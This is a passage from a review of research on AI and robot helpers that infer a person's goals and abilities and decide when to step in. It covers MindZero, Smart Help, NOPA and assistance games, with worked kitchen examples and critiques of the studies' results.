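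Zhang and colleagues compared MindZero with the same small models before training and with three large models: Qwen3-235B (2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Gemini-3-Flash (December 2025). The large models ran in non-thinking mode, answering without first writing out their reasoning, because a helper has to act in real time. The table gives speedups in percent.

| Source of the goals | Gridworld | Home |
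|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| MindZero, Qwen3, 4 billion | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| MindZero, Qwen3, 8 billion | 24.5 | not tested |

The gridworld versions of Qwen3 also take images as input. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash scored zero in the gridworld because the goals they predicted kept changing, so the helper turned back and forth and never picked up an object.

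This comparison was not quite even, because MindZero's model received a hint that the baselines did not. Its instructions stated that the recipient always picks up the nearer object first, and the model had to name the objects in that order. Some of the gap in the gridworld may therefore come from the hint rather than the training, and the results don't show how much.

The home is a better comparison, and there the trained model leads Gemini-3-Flash by only 1.4 percentage points, on 16 test episodes run three times each. The appendix also lists one of the two test apartments among the training apartments, though the main text describes the test and training apartments as different. The gain over the untrained model, from 2.3 to 19.1 percent, is much less likely to be due to chance. The trained model also gave more useful goals than Qwen3-235B, the model that had judged its answers during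 training, with less than a fifth of the computation. Newer models, or the same models with thinking turned on, might do better than these baselines.

Training barely helped Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 2.3 to only 4.3 percent in the home. The model could not produce lists in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples from another small model, and they suspect that it also learned the poor quality of those examples. Yet when they trained the same model to answer two-choice questions about a person's goals and beliefs in a home, it got 77.8 percent right, the best result of any MindZero model on that test. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68 percent of the gridworld questions correctly but gave no speedup there. A good score on questions about goals is therefore weak evidence that a model can help, since a helper has to keep its beliefs steady from one step to the next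 and come up with the candidate goals itself.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model in the home. The full method gave a speedup of 19.1 percent, compared with 17.0 percent without the prior, 10.3 percent with one goal instead of ten, and 5.2 percent without the spread term. The prior matters because the likelihood alone favours goals that include every object in the home, since anything the recipient picks up fits such a goal.

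The last result is a little puzzling. According to the formula, a model without the spread term should learn to put all its probability on one goal, and its helper should do about as well as a single-goal helper, but it did only half as well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence, which explains why the helper did worse than the full method but not why it did worse than the single-goal helper.

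### Twelve people with a helper

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 12 students at Johns Hopkins University. The students carried out four household tasks in the simulator, either alone or with a helper that took its goals from one of three models. The average speedup was 2.6 percent with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7 percent with MindZero and 23.4 percent with Gemini-3-Flash.

MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), but with standard errors of more than 6 percentage points, a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. It does not establish that the two are equally good. The results for single tasks are more informative about the untrained model:

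| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 steps | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 steps | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 steps | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 steps | 119 | 97 | 91 |

People were slower with the untrained model than on their own in two of the four tasks. Averaged over the four tasks, the untrained model saved them half a step, MindZero saved about 11 steps, and Gemini-3-Flash saved between 13 and 14. MindZero was the only small model in this comparison that saved steps in every task.

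MindZero does not model recursive reasoning, so it cannot represent a recipient who changes plans because they expect help. Its likelihoods also assume that a recipient who wants something will go and get it, which is false when the recipient is unable to.

### Unable or unwilling

Suppose that half of all recipients who set the table want glasses, which are on a high shelf, and that one recipient in five cannot reach the shelf. A recipient who wants glasses and can reach them goes for them first 90 percent of the time. The helper sees a recipient walk past the shelf. If it assumes that everyone can reach the glasses, its belief that this recipient wants them falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.09. If it takes reach into account, the probability of walking past despite wanting glasses is

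0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

and the belief falls only to 0.28 / 1.28, or 0.22. Moreover, if this recipient does want glasses, there is a 71 percent chance (0.2 / 0.28) that they are out of reach. A helper that ignores ability is thus most likely to rule out a goal when the recipient most needs help with it.

*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to infer goals and abilities together. The simulated recipients made breakfast, made coffee or tidied up in 30 kitchens, 20 for training and 10 for testing. Six numbers between 0 and 1 described each recipient's abilities: how high it could reach, how much it could lift, and how well it could open, close, switch on and switch off things. Unlike MindZero, the network learned from labelled data, about 60,000 short recordings marked with the recipient's true goal and abilities. It inferred the goal correctly 83.6 percent of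 the time. However, more than half of the recordings were labelled "wait" or as having no goal, so this figure may overstate how well the network recognises what a recipient is working on.

The helper then learned its policy from a reward that depended on the recipient's ability. It earned 20 points for finishing one of the recipient's goals, but lost 30 if the recipient could have finished it alone, for a net loss of 10. This 30-point penalty was meant to represent the discomfort of unwanted help, and it pushes the helper towards the bottleneck, the step that blocks the recipient. The helper also lost 0.12 points for each step and 20 for leaving the task unfinished. In one example, the recipient carries a potato to the microwave but can't open the door. A helper trained without the penalty for unwanted help opens the door and later also switches the microwave off, while one trained with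 it only opens the door.

The table shows how often the pair completed the task. It also shows helping necessity, a score for how much of the helper's work the recipient could not have done alone.

| Helper | Tasks completed | Helping necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, by prompting | 0.345 | 0.382 |
| Trained without penalty or abilities | 0.374 | 0.375 |
| Trained without penalty | 0.419 | 0.408 |
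| Same, trained for longer | 0.488 | 0.455 |
| Penalty added after basic training | 0.483 | 0.498 |
| Penalty from the start | 0.181 | 0.193 |
| Planner that knows the true goal | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Information about abilities raised completion by 4.5 percentage points. The penalty made help more selective with almost no drop in completed tasks, but only if the helper had already learned to help. When the penalty applied from the start, the helper rarely learned to do anything useful. The necessity scores warrant some caution. The paper's formula counts a failed task as zero, so the score could never exceed the share of completed tasks, yet it does in several rows. Cao and colleagues must have calculated it another way.

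The test also excluded all recipients who could finish the task alone, so it measures whether a helper picks the right part of a task to help with, but not whether it holds back when a recipient doesn't need help. No people took part, so discomfort was represented only by a number in the reward.

### Learning about one partner over several tasks

A partner's goal can change from one task to the next, but its abilities, such as whether it can reach a high shelf, stay the same. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, use this to estimate one partner's abilities over several tasks. The helper knows the goal in each task, so it has to find out only what the partner can do. It needs no labelled recordings and no training on other partners.

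Abilities here are a list of yes-or-no entries, such as "can pick things up in the kitchen". After each task, the method draws 500 such lists at random. For each, it plans how the pair would have done the task if the partner had exactly these abilities, and it keeps the list if the plan is close enough to what happened. The estimated probability that the partner has ability i is then

θ_i = (kept lists that include ability i) / (all kept lists)

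The count includes lists kept after earlier tasks. When planning the next task, the helper assumes the partner has every ability with θ_i above 0.5. This method approximates Bayesian inference when the likelihood cannot be calculated directly.

In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost free of errors after five tasks. The simulated partner could overrule the helper whenever their plans conflicted, and at first it did so for about 75 percent of actions. After five tasks, the rate fell below 5 percent for a partner with few abilities and below 30 percent for one with nearly all of them. Most of the remaining conflicts with the more capable partner seem to have been about the order of the work, since the two plans mostly matched on who should do what.

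The results were weaker in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where a pair can make the same dish in many equally good ways. A helper that knows only that its partner can chop both tomatoes and lettuce can't predict which the partner will chop first. The method still got only about two of ten abilities wrong after five tasks, and it gave the partner fewer impossible jobs, but the partner overruled it nearly as often as before.

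This variety also causes errors in the estimates, because the method makes only one plan for each list of abilities and discards the list if the partner acts differently, even if the list is correct. Tisnikar and colleagues made a second version that generates up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them fits. They tested both versions on recordings of 15 people, who each played 15 rounds of Overcooked with some of their actions disabled. The second version lowered the share of wrongly inferred abilities from 0.49 to 0.29 for players who could not handle vegetables, from 0.75 to 0.39 for those who could not cut or deliver, and from 0.46 to 0.27 for those who could not handle plates or deliver.

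Considering many plans is clearly better than considering one, but on human players the method has not yet shown much advantage over assuming full ability. A player who cannot handle lettuce, onions or tomatoes lacks three of the ten abilities, and so does one who cannot handle either of the two plates or deliver. A helper that assumed these players could do everything would have misjudged 30% of their abilities, hardly more than the improved method did.

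A network can also learn about a partner's abilities without estimating them separately. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a network with memory to play Overcooked with partners who were fast or slow at each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The network was rewarded only for the soup and, early on, for steps towards it, but it could tell its partner which job to do. Simple classifiers could predict the partner's speed at each job from the network's memory, with increasing accuracy as a round went on. When the partner changed halfway through from being fast at one job to being fast at the other, soup production later recovered.

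The ability to assign jobs mattered. A network that trained with the same variety of partners but could not direct them stored much less information about their speeds, even less than a network that had trained with only one partner. Training with many different partners is therefore not enough to make a helper learn what each of them can do. In these experiments, the helper learned this well only when it had to make a decision that depended on its partners' abilities.

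## Helping while several goals are still possible

A helper often has to choose how to act while it is still unsure which of several goals the other agent has. An assistance game is a mathematical formulation of this choice.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a Markov game with two players and one reward. It has a set of states, a set of actions for the recipient, another for the helper, and a set of possible goals. Chance first draws a starting state and a goal g from a distribution that both players know, but only the recipient sees g. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action, and chance picks the next state. Both then receive the reward R(s, a, h; g), where s is the state, a the recipient's action and h the helper's. The goal stays fixed until the game ends. The best pair of policies maximises

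J = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, h_t; g) ]

In the kitchen with the plates, the goal g is either "set table" or "load dishwasher", and the reward could be −1 for every step until the job is done.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined the game in this form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They point out that a robot using inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from behaviour, should not simply copy the goals it infers. If it learns that someone wants coffee every morning, it should bring that person coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

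Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already studied a closely related model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In this model, the recipient and the helper take turns, and the helper may choose to do nothing. The recipient's policy, good or bad, is a fixed part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the recipient as a second decision-maker, who may choose an action partly because of what the helper will learn from it.

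### One agent and a hidden state

If the recipient's policy is fixed, the helper no longer faces a game. Write π(a | s, g) for the probability that a recipient with goal g takes action a in state s, and T for the probabilities of the next state. If the helper takes action h, the next state is s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, g, h) = Σ_a π(a | s, g) · T(s′ | s, a, h)

The helper's problem has the form of a single-agent Markov decision process, except that the helper cannot see one part of the state, the goal. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The recipient's actions are evidence about the goal, and the helper uses them to update its belief with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. The current visible state and this belief together contain everything from the past that the helper needs to act optimally. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025)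 use this reduction in *AssistanceZero* to train a building assistant for Minecraft.

A similar reduction works when the recipient's policy is not fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the helper an action and the recipient a rule with one action for each goal. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, with no more hidden states than before, but the number of possible instructions is huge. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ rules for the recipient, nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the recipient's full knowledge to reduce the computation exponentially. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the method is still too slow for a robot that has to plan while someone waits.

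Fern and colleagues prove that finding the helper's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when the recipient's policy is fixed, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. In the games they use in the proof, however, the recipient's actions give no useful evidence about its goal until the end. People usually reveal their goals sooner, for example by walking to a cupboard or opening a folder, so simple rules may work well in practice.

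### Acting on a belief

The simplest rule is to pick the likeliest goal and help with that. A second rule averages over the belief. For each goal, the helper works out V_g(h), the value of action h if g is the recipient's goal, and then chooses the action with the highest

V(h) = Σ_g P(g) · V_g(h)

A third rule prefers actions that are useful under as many goals as possible.

In a slightly harsher version of the kitchen, carrying a plate to the table saves the recipient 4 steps if the goal is "set table" and costs it 8 if the goal is "load dishwasher". The helper could also clear a passage that the recipient will use in either case, which saves 2 steps. Each job costs the helper 1 in effort. With a belief of 0.5 in each goal, the plate is worth

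0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 8 − 1 = −3

and clearing the passage is worth 2 − 1 = +1. The values change as the recipient walks towards the cupboard at the table's end of the room. The beliefs in the table below come from the earlier calculation with β = 0.5.

| Steps towards the cupboard | Belief in "set table" | Carry plate to table | Clear passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.2 | 1 |
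| 2 | 0.881 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2.4 | 1 |

A helper that follows the most likely goal picks up the plate after the first step, when doing so still has a negative expected value. Carrying the plate becomes better than doing nothing at a belief of 0.75, the intervention threshold for this job. The averaging helper clears the passage until the second step and then switches to the plate. A helper that only counts the goals an action serves would keep clearing passages after the third step, when carrying the plate is worth more than twice as much. Averaging gives the best choice in every row, but the helper has to know how much each action gains or loses under each goal.

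Laidlaw and colleagues designed a Minecraft game in which the recipient of help is building one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They included some jobs, such as digging a foundation, that a helper can do knowing very little about which house it is, and others, such as adding the final decorations, that require knowing a lot.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares averaging with a fourth rule, sampling, which picks one goal at random, weighted by the inferred probabilities, and follows the best plan for it. In the paper's puzzles, agents collect keys to reach gems behind locked doors. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, averaging kept both likely goals reachable, and sampling was less safe. In one problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, averaging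 failed, while sampling sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

Averaging also gives no value to information, because it treats the goal as known after the helper's next action, whatever that action is. Suppose the helper can ask "table or dishwasher?" and always gets a true answer, but asking reduces the reward by 1. If it has time for only one job, asking first is worth 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 when the answer is "table", and the same when it is "dishwasher" if the numbers are symmetrical. This is better than clearing the passage. A helper using the averaging rule would never ask, because the rule counts the penalty for asking but no benefit. Fern and colleagues suggest adding a short search over future beliefs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the helper can ask questions as part of an assistance game played in conversation. It has a fixed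 model of the user and estimates what an answer would be worth. The simulated users differ from that model, so the test doesn't give the helper a perfect model, which it would not have with real people.

### When wrong help does no harm

Fern and colleagues found a setting in which a simple rule has a guarantee. At each step, the helper offers to assist with one action, for example by opening a door that the recipient would otherwise have to open to take that action. The recipient always accepts an offer that suits its goal and ignores any other offer without penalty. The helper keeps a list of the goals still consistent with what the recipient has done, and makes the offer that suits the goals with the highest total prior probability.

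If the helper always offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining probability, each rejection removes at least half of that probability. When the offer suits at least half, rejecting it rules those goals out. When it suits less than half, so does whatever the recipient does instead, and the goals that action doesn't suit are ruled out. With |G| equally likely goals, the recipient can reject at most log₂|G| offers, which is ten for 1,024 goals, however long the task. In some cases even the best possible helper has, on average, half that many offers rejected, so no helper can do much better in general.

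The guarantee depends on wrong offers being harmless. It covers an assistant that suggests a shortcut to the wrong folder, but not one that carries a plate to the wrong end of the kitchen.

In 2014, Fern and colleagues also tested the averaging rule with 12 graduate students. Each student moved an agent through a seven-by-seven grid to collect wood, food or gold, and had to open the door between one square and the next unless the helper had already done so. Two versions of the rule saved 55 and 51 percent of the students' actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. With simulated users, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 percent, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In this game, the averaging rule captures most of the benefit without that search.

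### NOPA

Helping with household tasks is harder because there are more possible goals and a misplaced object has to be fetched back. A helper using NOPA, a 2023 method by Puig and colleagues, keeps many guesses about the goal and looks for a useful step that many of them share.

A neural network compares the home's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts the recipient's next 15 steps. A goal together with its predicted plan is called a particle. NOPA discards a particle if the recipient does something that is not in its plan. When no particles remain, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 new goals. Puig and colleagues gave the network only the two states, not the path between them, because it was trained on recordings of recipients working alone, and a helper changes the path.

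NOPA then looks for a subgoal, such as "a plate is on the kitchen table", and gives each candidate e the value

V(e) = p(e) · max(L_rec(e) − L_help(e), 0) − L_help(e) − 5 · D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of particles that include e, either in the final goal or on the way to it. L_rec(e) is the number of steps the recipient would take to bring e about alone, and L_help(e) is the number the helper would take. D(e) measures how much further e would take the home from its original state.

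Including states on the way to the goal makes a large difference because particles with different goals can share them. Suppose the recipient has picked up two forks. In every particle, the goal is to set two places, but half of the particles specify the kitchen table and half the coffee table. "Plate on the kitchen table" appears in only half of the particles, while "plate in the recipient's hand" can appear in all of them. NOPA therefore hands the plates to the recipient, who can take them to either table.

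The last term lets NOPA undo mistaken help. Suppose NOPA is holding a fork that nobody needs any more, and putting it back takes three steps. The first term is zero because putting the fork back does not advance the task. If D counts one for each object out of place, putting the fork back lowers D by one, which adds 5, so the value is 0 − 3 + 5 = 2. Leaving an object in its original place has a value of 0, so NOPA waits if every other subgoal has a negative value.

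To test NOPA, Puig and colleagues introduced Online Watch-And-Help. The helper has to infer the goal while the recipient is working, whereas in the older Watch-And-Help test it first saw a recording of the whole task. The online version has 661 goals, which involve setting a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. The researchers trained the neural network on 6,000 recordings from five apartments, then ran 100 test episodes of up to 250 steps each in two other apartments.

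NOPA had the highest speedup of all the helpers that had to infer the goal. Keeping several guesses gave it a higher speedup than a helper that followed only the network's most likely goal, and the advantage was larger when the network had trained on only 300 recordings and made worse proposals. MindZero also gave less speedup when Zhang and colleagues limited it to one goal. Without the check against predicted plans, NOPA took much longer to find the goal and gave a significantly lower speedup. Without the option of putting things back, it was slightly slower and caused 11.2 percent more unnecessary changes to the home.

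Another helper ignored the recipient's behaviour, drew goals at random and worked on the subgoal that most of them shared. Its speedup was low. This suggests that actions useful under many goals help little if the helper never narrows the goals down.

The recipient in this test was a program that chose its steps with the same kind of planner NOPA used to predict them, which makes inference easier than it would be with a person. Puig and colleagues therefore also ran 40 trials with ten people, who worked alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA again did best, and its speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the program in the same ten episodes (p = 0.40). However, a test with ten episodes could have missed a moderate drop in speedup.

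### Recipients who act to be understood

NOPA models the recipient as acting as if it were alone. In an assistance game, a recipient can often do better by making its goal clear, even if it earns less reward at first.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a paperclip is worth g to the recipient and a staple is worth 1 − g, where g is between 0 and 1. The recipient first makes two items, in any combination. The helper sees them and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

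Suppose g = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A recipient who considers only its own two items makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The helper then concludes that g is below 0.5, uses the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the recipient had made one of each, the helper would have concluded that the two are worth the same and made 50 of each, worth 50. The recipient would have lost 0.02 on its own items and gained 4.1 on the helper's.

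Making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives 92 · (1 − g), so one of each is better than two staples when g is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the recipient should keep making one of each until g reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. A recipient acting alone would make one of each only when g is exactly 0.5. A helper that assumes its recipient acts as if alone therefore gives the recipient a reason to act differently.

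In a second test, the recipient steered a robot across a grid to show it where the rewards were. Recipients who chose their routes to teach visited both valuable areas, while those who only collected reward went to the best area and stayed there. Over 500 random reward settings, the robot learned the rewards more accurately from the teaching routes and performed better afterwards. It did best when it assumed that the recipient was fairly rational but made some errors. If it assumed perfect rationality, many different reward settings would lead to the same route, so the recipient could not show the robot which one was correct.

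*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) builds on this two-sided reasoning. A pedagogic recipient chooses actions that teach, and a pragmatic helper interprets those actions assuming they are meant to teach. Each has to reason about the other's reasoning, which could go on forever. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning is enough in some games.

### One round of reasoning about each other

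The Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response method applies to the earlier block game. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The helper's prior probability for the first shape is 0.2.

The method starts with an imagined recipient who builds as if alone and an imagined plain helper who expects such a recipient and usually, but not always, makes the better move. With β = 1 for its choices, the plain helper places a block at the side 34 percent of the time after the recipient places one at the side, and 88 percent of the time after the recipient places one on top.

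Next comes a recipient who plans around the plain helper. This recipient can expect the following scores:

| Recipient's goal | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best first move. The real helper expects the recipient to plan this way, so it takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape. After that move, it gives the first shape a probability of 0.31 if it assumes the recipient has β = 1, 0.71 for β = 5, and 0.95 for β = 10, compared with the plain helper's limit of 0.33.

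A recipient who wants the second shape prefers one first move over the other only because the plain helper sometimes makes errors. Without those errors, both moves would score 2. The preference weakens quickly as errors become rarer. With β = 5 for the plain helper, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.44 to 0.07, so the recipient has to be much more rational to signal reliably.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round gives an optimal pair of policies under the two earlier conditions, that every goal has its own signal and that signalling carries no penalty. With a perfectly rational recipient, the pair scores as well as a pair with no hidden information, which is the highest score any pair can reach.

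An algorithm can check both conditions and return the signals in time proportional to the product of the number of goals and the two players' numbers of actions. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, because three moves cannot distinguish infinitely many values of g, and a recipient with g = 0.49 has to give up some reward to signal. A household task with hundreds of goals and only a few informative first moves would probably fail too. How well one round of reasoning works in such games is an open question.

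### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The recipient and helper can also develop their signals through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a pair that plays T short rounds. The recipient's preference may change from one round to the next. In each round, the recipient takes an action, the helper sees it and responds, and both see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

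They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight. One rule gives the recipient an action for each preference, and the other gives the helper a response to each of those actions. For a chosen fraction α,

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward of the actual pair)

Suppose the best fixed pair would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds and the actual pair earned 600. With α = 1, the regret is 300. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, the target falls to about 569 points and the regret is about −31, because the pair earned more than the target.

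Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players. At α = 1 − 1/e, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so regret per round shrinks towards zero, halving with every 16-fold increase in the number of rounds. In the long run, the two players earn at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the recipient announce a new rule through a sequence of actions, the bound improves to about T^(1/2), and regret per round halves with every fourfold increase in rounds.

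The first difficulty is the number of possible pairs of rules. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. However, the algorithm needs to search only over the helper's rule, because the recipient can choose its best action once the helper's responses are fixed. The helper's rule is like a menu that pairs each action the recipient might take with a response, and its value for any preference is the value of its best item. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already long, and algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible value.

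The two players must also coordinate without a common controller. The recipient runs an algorithm that computes good joint rules, follows its own half of them, and rarely switches rules. For each of the recipient's actions, the helper separately learns which response earns the most reward, and adapts when the recipient switches.

To show why no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, the paper uses a game in which the recipient's action is only a signal. Suppose the recipient wants one of several hundred objects and presses one of k buttons, and the helper responds with a tray of objects. Choosing k trays that together hold as many of these objects as possible is the maximum coverage problem. Adding trays one at a time, always taking the one with the most new objects, covers at least 1 − 1/e of what the best k trays would cover. Guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard. An efficient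 learner that guaranteed a larger fraction in assistance games could do the same for maximum coverage, which is impossible unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

The limit applies to the hardest games, so a pair may do much better than 63 percent in an ordinary one. The guarantee also depends on conditions that household help rarely meets. The helper has to see the reward after every round, but a robot in a kitchen seldom learns how many steps it has saved. The recipient has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which people will not do. The sequence of preferences also can't depend on what the pair does. If an opponent could choose each preference after studying the pair's past behaviour, a pair with three preferences and two signals would fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round on average,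 however long it practised.

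## Deciding whether and when to step in

A helper that has a belief about the goal and a plan for advancing it can still choose to do nothing. This is often better, because wrong help, interruptions and the helper's own effort all lower the joint reward.

### The intervention threshold

Let p be the helper's belief in the goal it would help with. Correct help saves B steps, wrong help loses L steps, and the helper spends c in effort either way. The expected value of helping is then

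p · B − (1 − p) · L − c

Doing nothing has a value of 0. Helping is better when the expression above is positive, which means when

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

With the earlier kitchen numbers (B = 4, L = 8 and c = 1) and the passage already clear, the threshold is 9/12, or 0.75. The helper's belief is only 0.731, so it waits.

If wrong help lost only 2 steps, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and if it lost 20, the threshold would rise to 0.875. When the effort is as large as the saving, helping isn't worthwhile however confident the helper is. A useful alternative also raises the threshold. If the passage were still blocked, clearing it would be worth 1, so carrying the plate would be better only if the helper's belief were above 10/12, or about 0.83. Designers can also reduce L directly. For instance, the gridworld helper of Zhang and colleagues follows fixed rules that make it yield to the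 recipient and keep out of its path.

Interruption should count toward c, since the recipient loses attention whether or not the help is right. Interruption is hard to measure in steps, so *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) simply assigns it a value.

The participants worked on problems with a budget that shrank by 1 cent every second and by another 5 cents each time the AI intervened, so an intervention had to save more than five seconds on average to leave them with more money.

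The idea of weighing help against uncertainty and interruption goes back at least to Eric Horvitz's 1999 work, which *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) credits for it. The shop assistant in that paper chooses among five interventions, including "Hold" (holding back), and forecasts the consequences of each.

### What waiting is worth

The threshold compares helping now with never helping, but a helper can usually help later instead. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act without a request, therefore compares the value of the best intervention available now with the value of staying silent, which includes the chance to watch a little longer and then step in.

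Suppose that correct help saves 4 steps if it comes after the recipient's first step towards the cupboard, 3 after the second and 2 after the third, because less of the job remains. L is still 8 and c is still 1. After two steps the belief is 0.881, and helping at once is worth

0.881 × 3 − 0.119 × 8 − 1 = 0.69

If the helper waits, the recipient's next step is towards the cupboard again with probability

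0.881 × 0.731 + 0.119 × 0.269 = 0.676

The belief then rises to 0.953, and help is worth 0.953 × 2 − 0.047 × 8 − 1 = 0.53. Otherwise the recipient steps back, the belief falls to 0.731, and the helper does best to stay out, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth

0.676 × 0.53 + 0.324 × 0 = 0.36

and the helper should act now. One step earlier, the same calculation favours waiting:

| Steps seen | Belief | Saving if right | Threshold | Help now | Wait |
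|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 4 | 0.75 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0 |

The threshold rises as the saving shrinks, so the longer a helper waits, the more confident it must be before it helps. If the saving stayed at 4 however long the helper watched, helping after two steps would be worth 1.57 and waiting for a third step would be worth at least 1.64, so the helper should keep watching even though its belief is well above 0.75.

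On average, watching leaves the helper's confidence unchanged. If its belief is 0.881, the next observation moves it to 0.953 with probability 0.676 or to 0.731 with probability 0.324, which average to 0.881 when weighted by their probabilities. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when a language model should hand a task to a stronger one, compares this to a stock option. An option has value even if the stock's expected price never changes, because its holder can exercise it if the price is good and otherwise let it lapse. Likewise, the helper can wait for news and step in only if it is good. The paper finds the best moment to hand over by working backwards from the last step, comparing the cost of handing over with the expected cost of continuing.

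### Value of assistance

Timing matters even when the helper knows the goal. In *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents*, Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren (2023) consider a robot that follows a planned path without being able to check its position, so its errors accumulate. A drone can correct the robot once. Their measure, value of assistance, is the expected cost of the rest of the path without the correction minus the expected cost with it. Helpfulness uses the same subtraction, but value of assistance predicts the benefit of helping at a particular moment.

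A drone that puts a robot back on its path achieves little if it comes very early or very late, because the benefit depends on both how much error has built up and how many steps remain. In one model, the variance of the robot's position grows by one unit per step. Correcting the position after l of m steps removes l units of variance from each of the remaining m − l steps, or l · (m − l) in total. On a ten-step path, this is 9 units after the first step, 25 after the fifth and 9 after the ninth. If the penalty for error grows in proportion to variance, the drone should come halfway. On a real map, the best time also depends on where the obstacles are.

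Amuzig and colleagues tested the forecasts on 100 random maps with 15 possible points of intervention each. The point where help saved the most in simulation ranked first in the forecasts on 60 percent of the maps and in the top three on 92 percent. The forecasts stayed close to the simulated savings even when the assumed growth in error was off by up to 25 percent.

They then drove a small robot along a six-metre path 155 times, with and without help, and scored the runs on 1,000 random cost maps. All but one of the 4,000 forecasts fell within one standard deviation of the measured saving, but this is a lenient test because individual runs varied a good deal. The measure also leaves out the drone's own costs, so it can be used to rank moments for helping but not to determine whether helping is worthwhile.

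### Thresholds from the costs of errors

In the kitchen example, B, L and c are given. A real assistant has to obtain these values or learn a policy that doesn't need them. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counted nine works that learn when to intervene and six that rely on rules or thresholds. People can inspect a rule, but it tends to fail when conditions change. A learned policy can adapt to each user, but its behavior is harder to predict.

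Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, combine the two approaches: a formula makes the decision, and a language model supplies the probabilities. The model estimates p_need, the probability that the user needs help, and p_accept, the probability that the user would accept an offer. A false alarm costs C_FA and a missed chance to help costs C_FN. An offer has an expected cost of (1 − p_accept) · C_FA, and silence has an expected cost of p_accept · p_need · C_FN. The assistant should therefore speak when

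p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need · C_FN)

When p_need = 1, this formula is equivalent to the kitchen rule. Wrong help there loses L + c = 9 and missed help forgoes B − c = 3, so the threshold for helping is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. The formula treats need and acceptance as independent, although people are presumably more willing to accept help they need.

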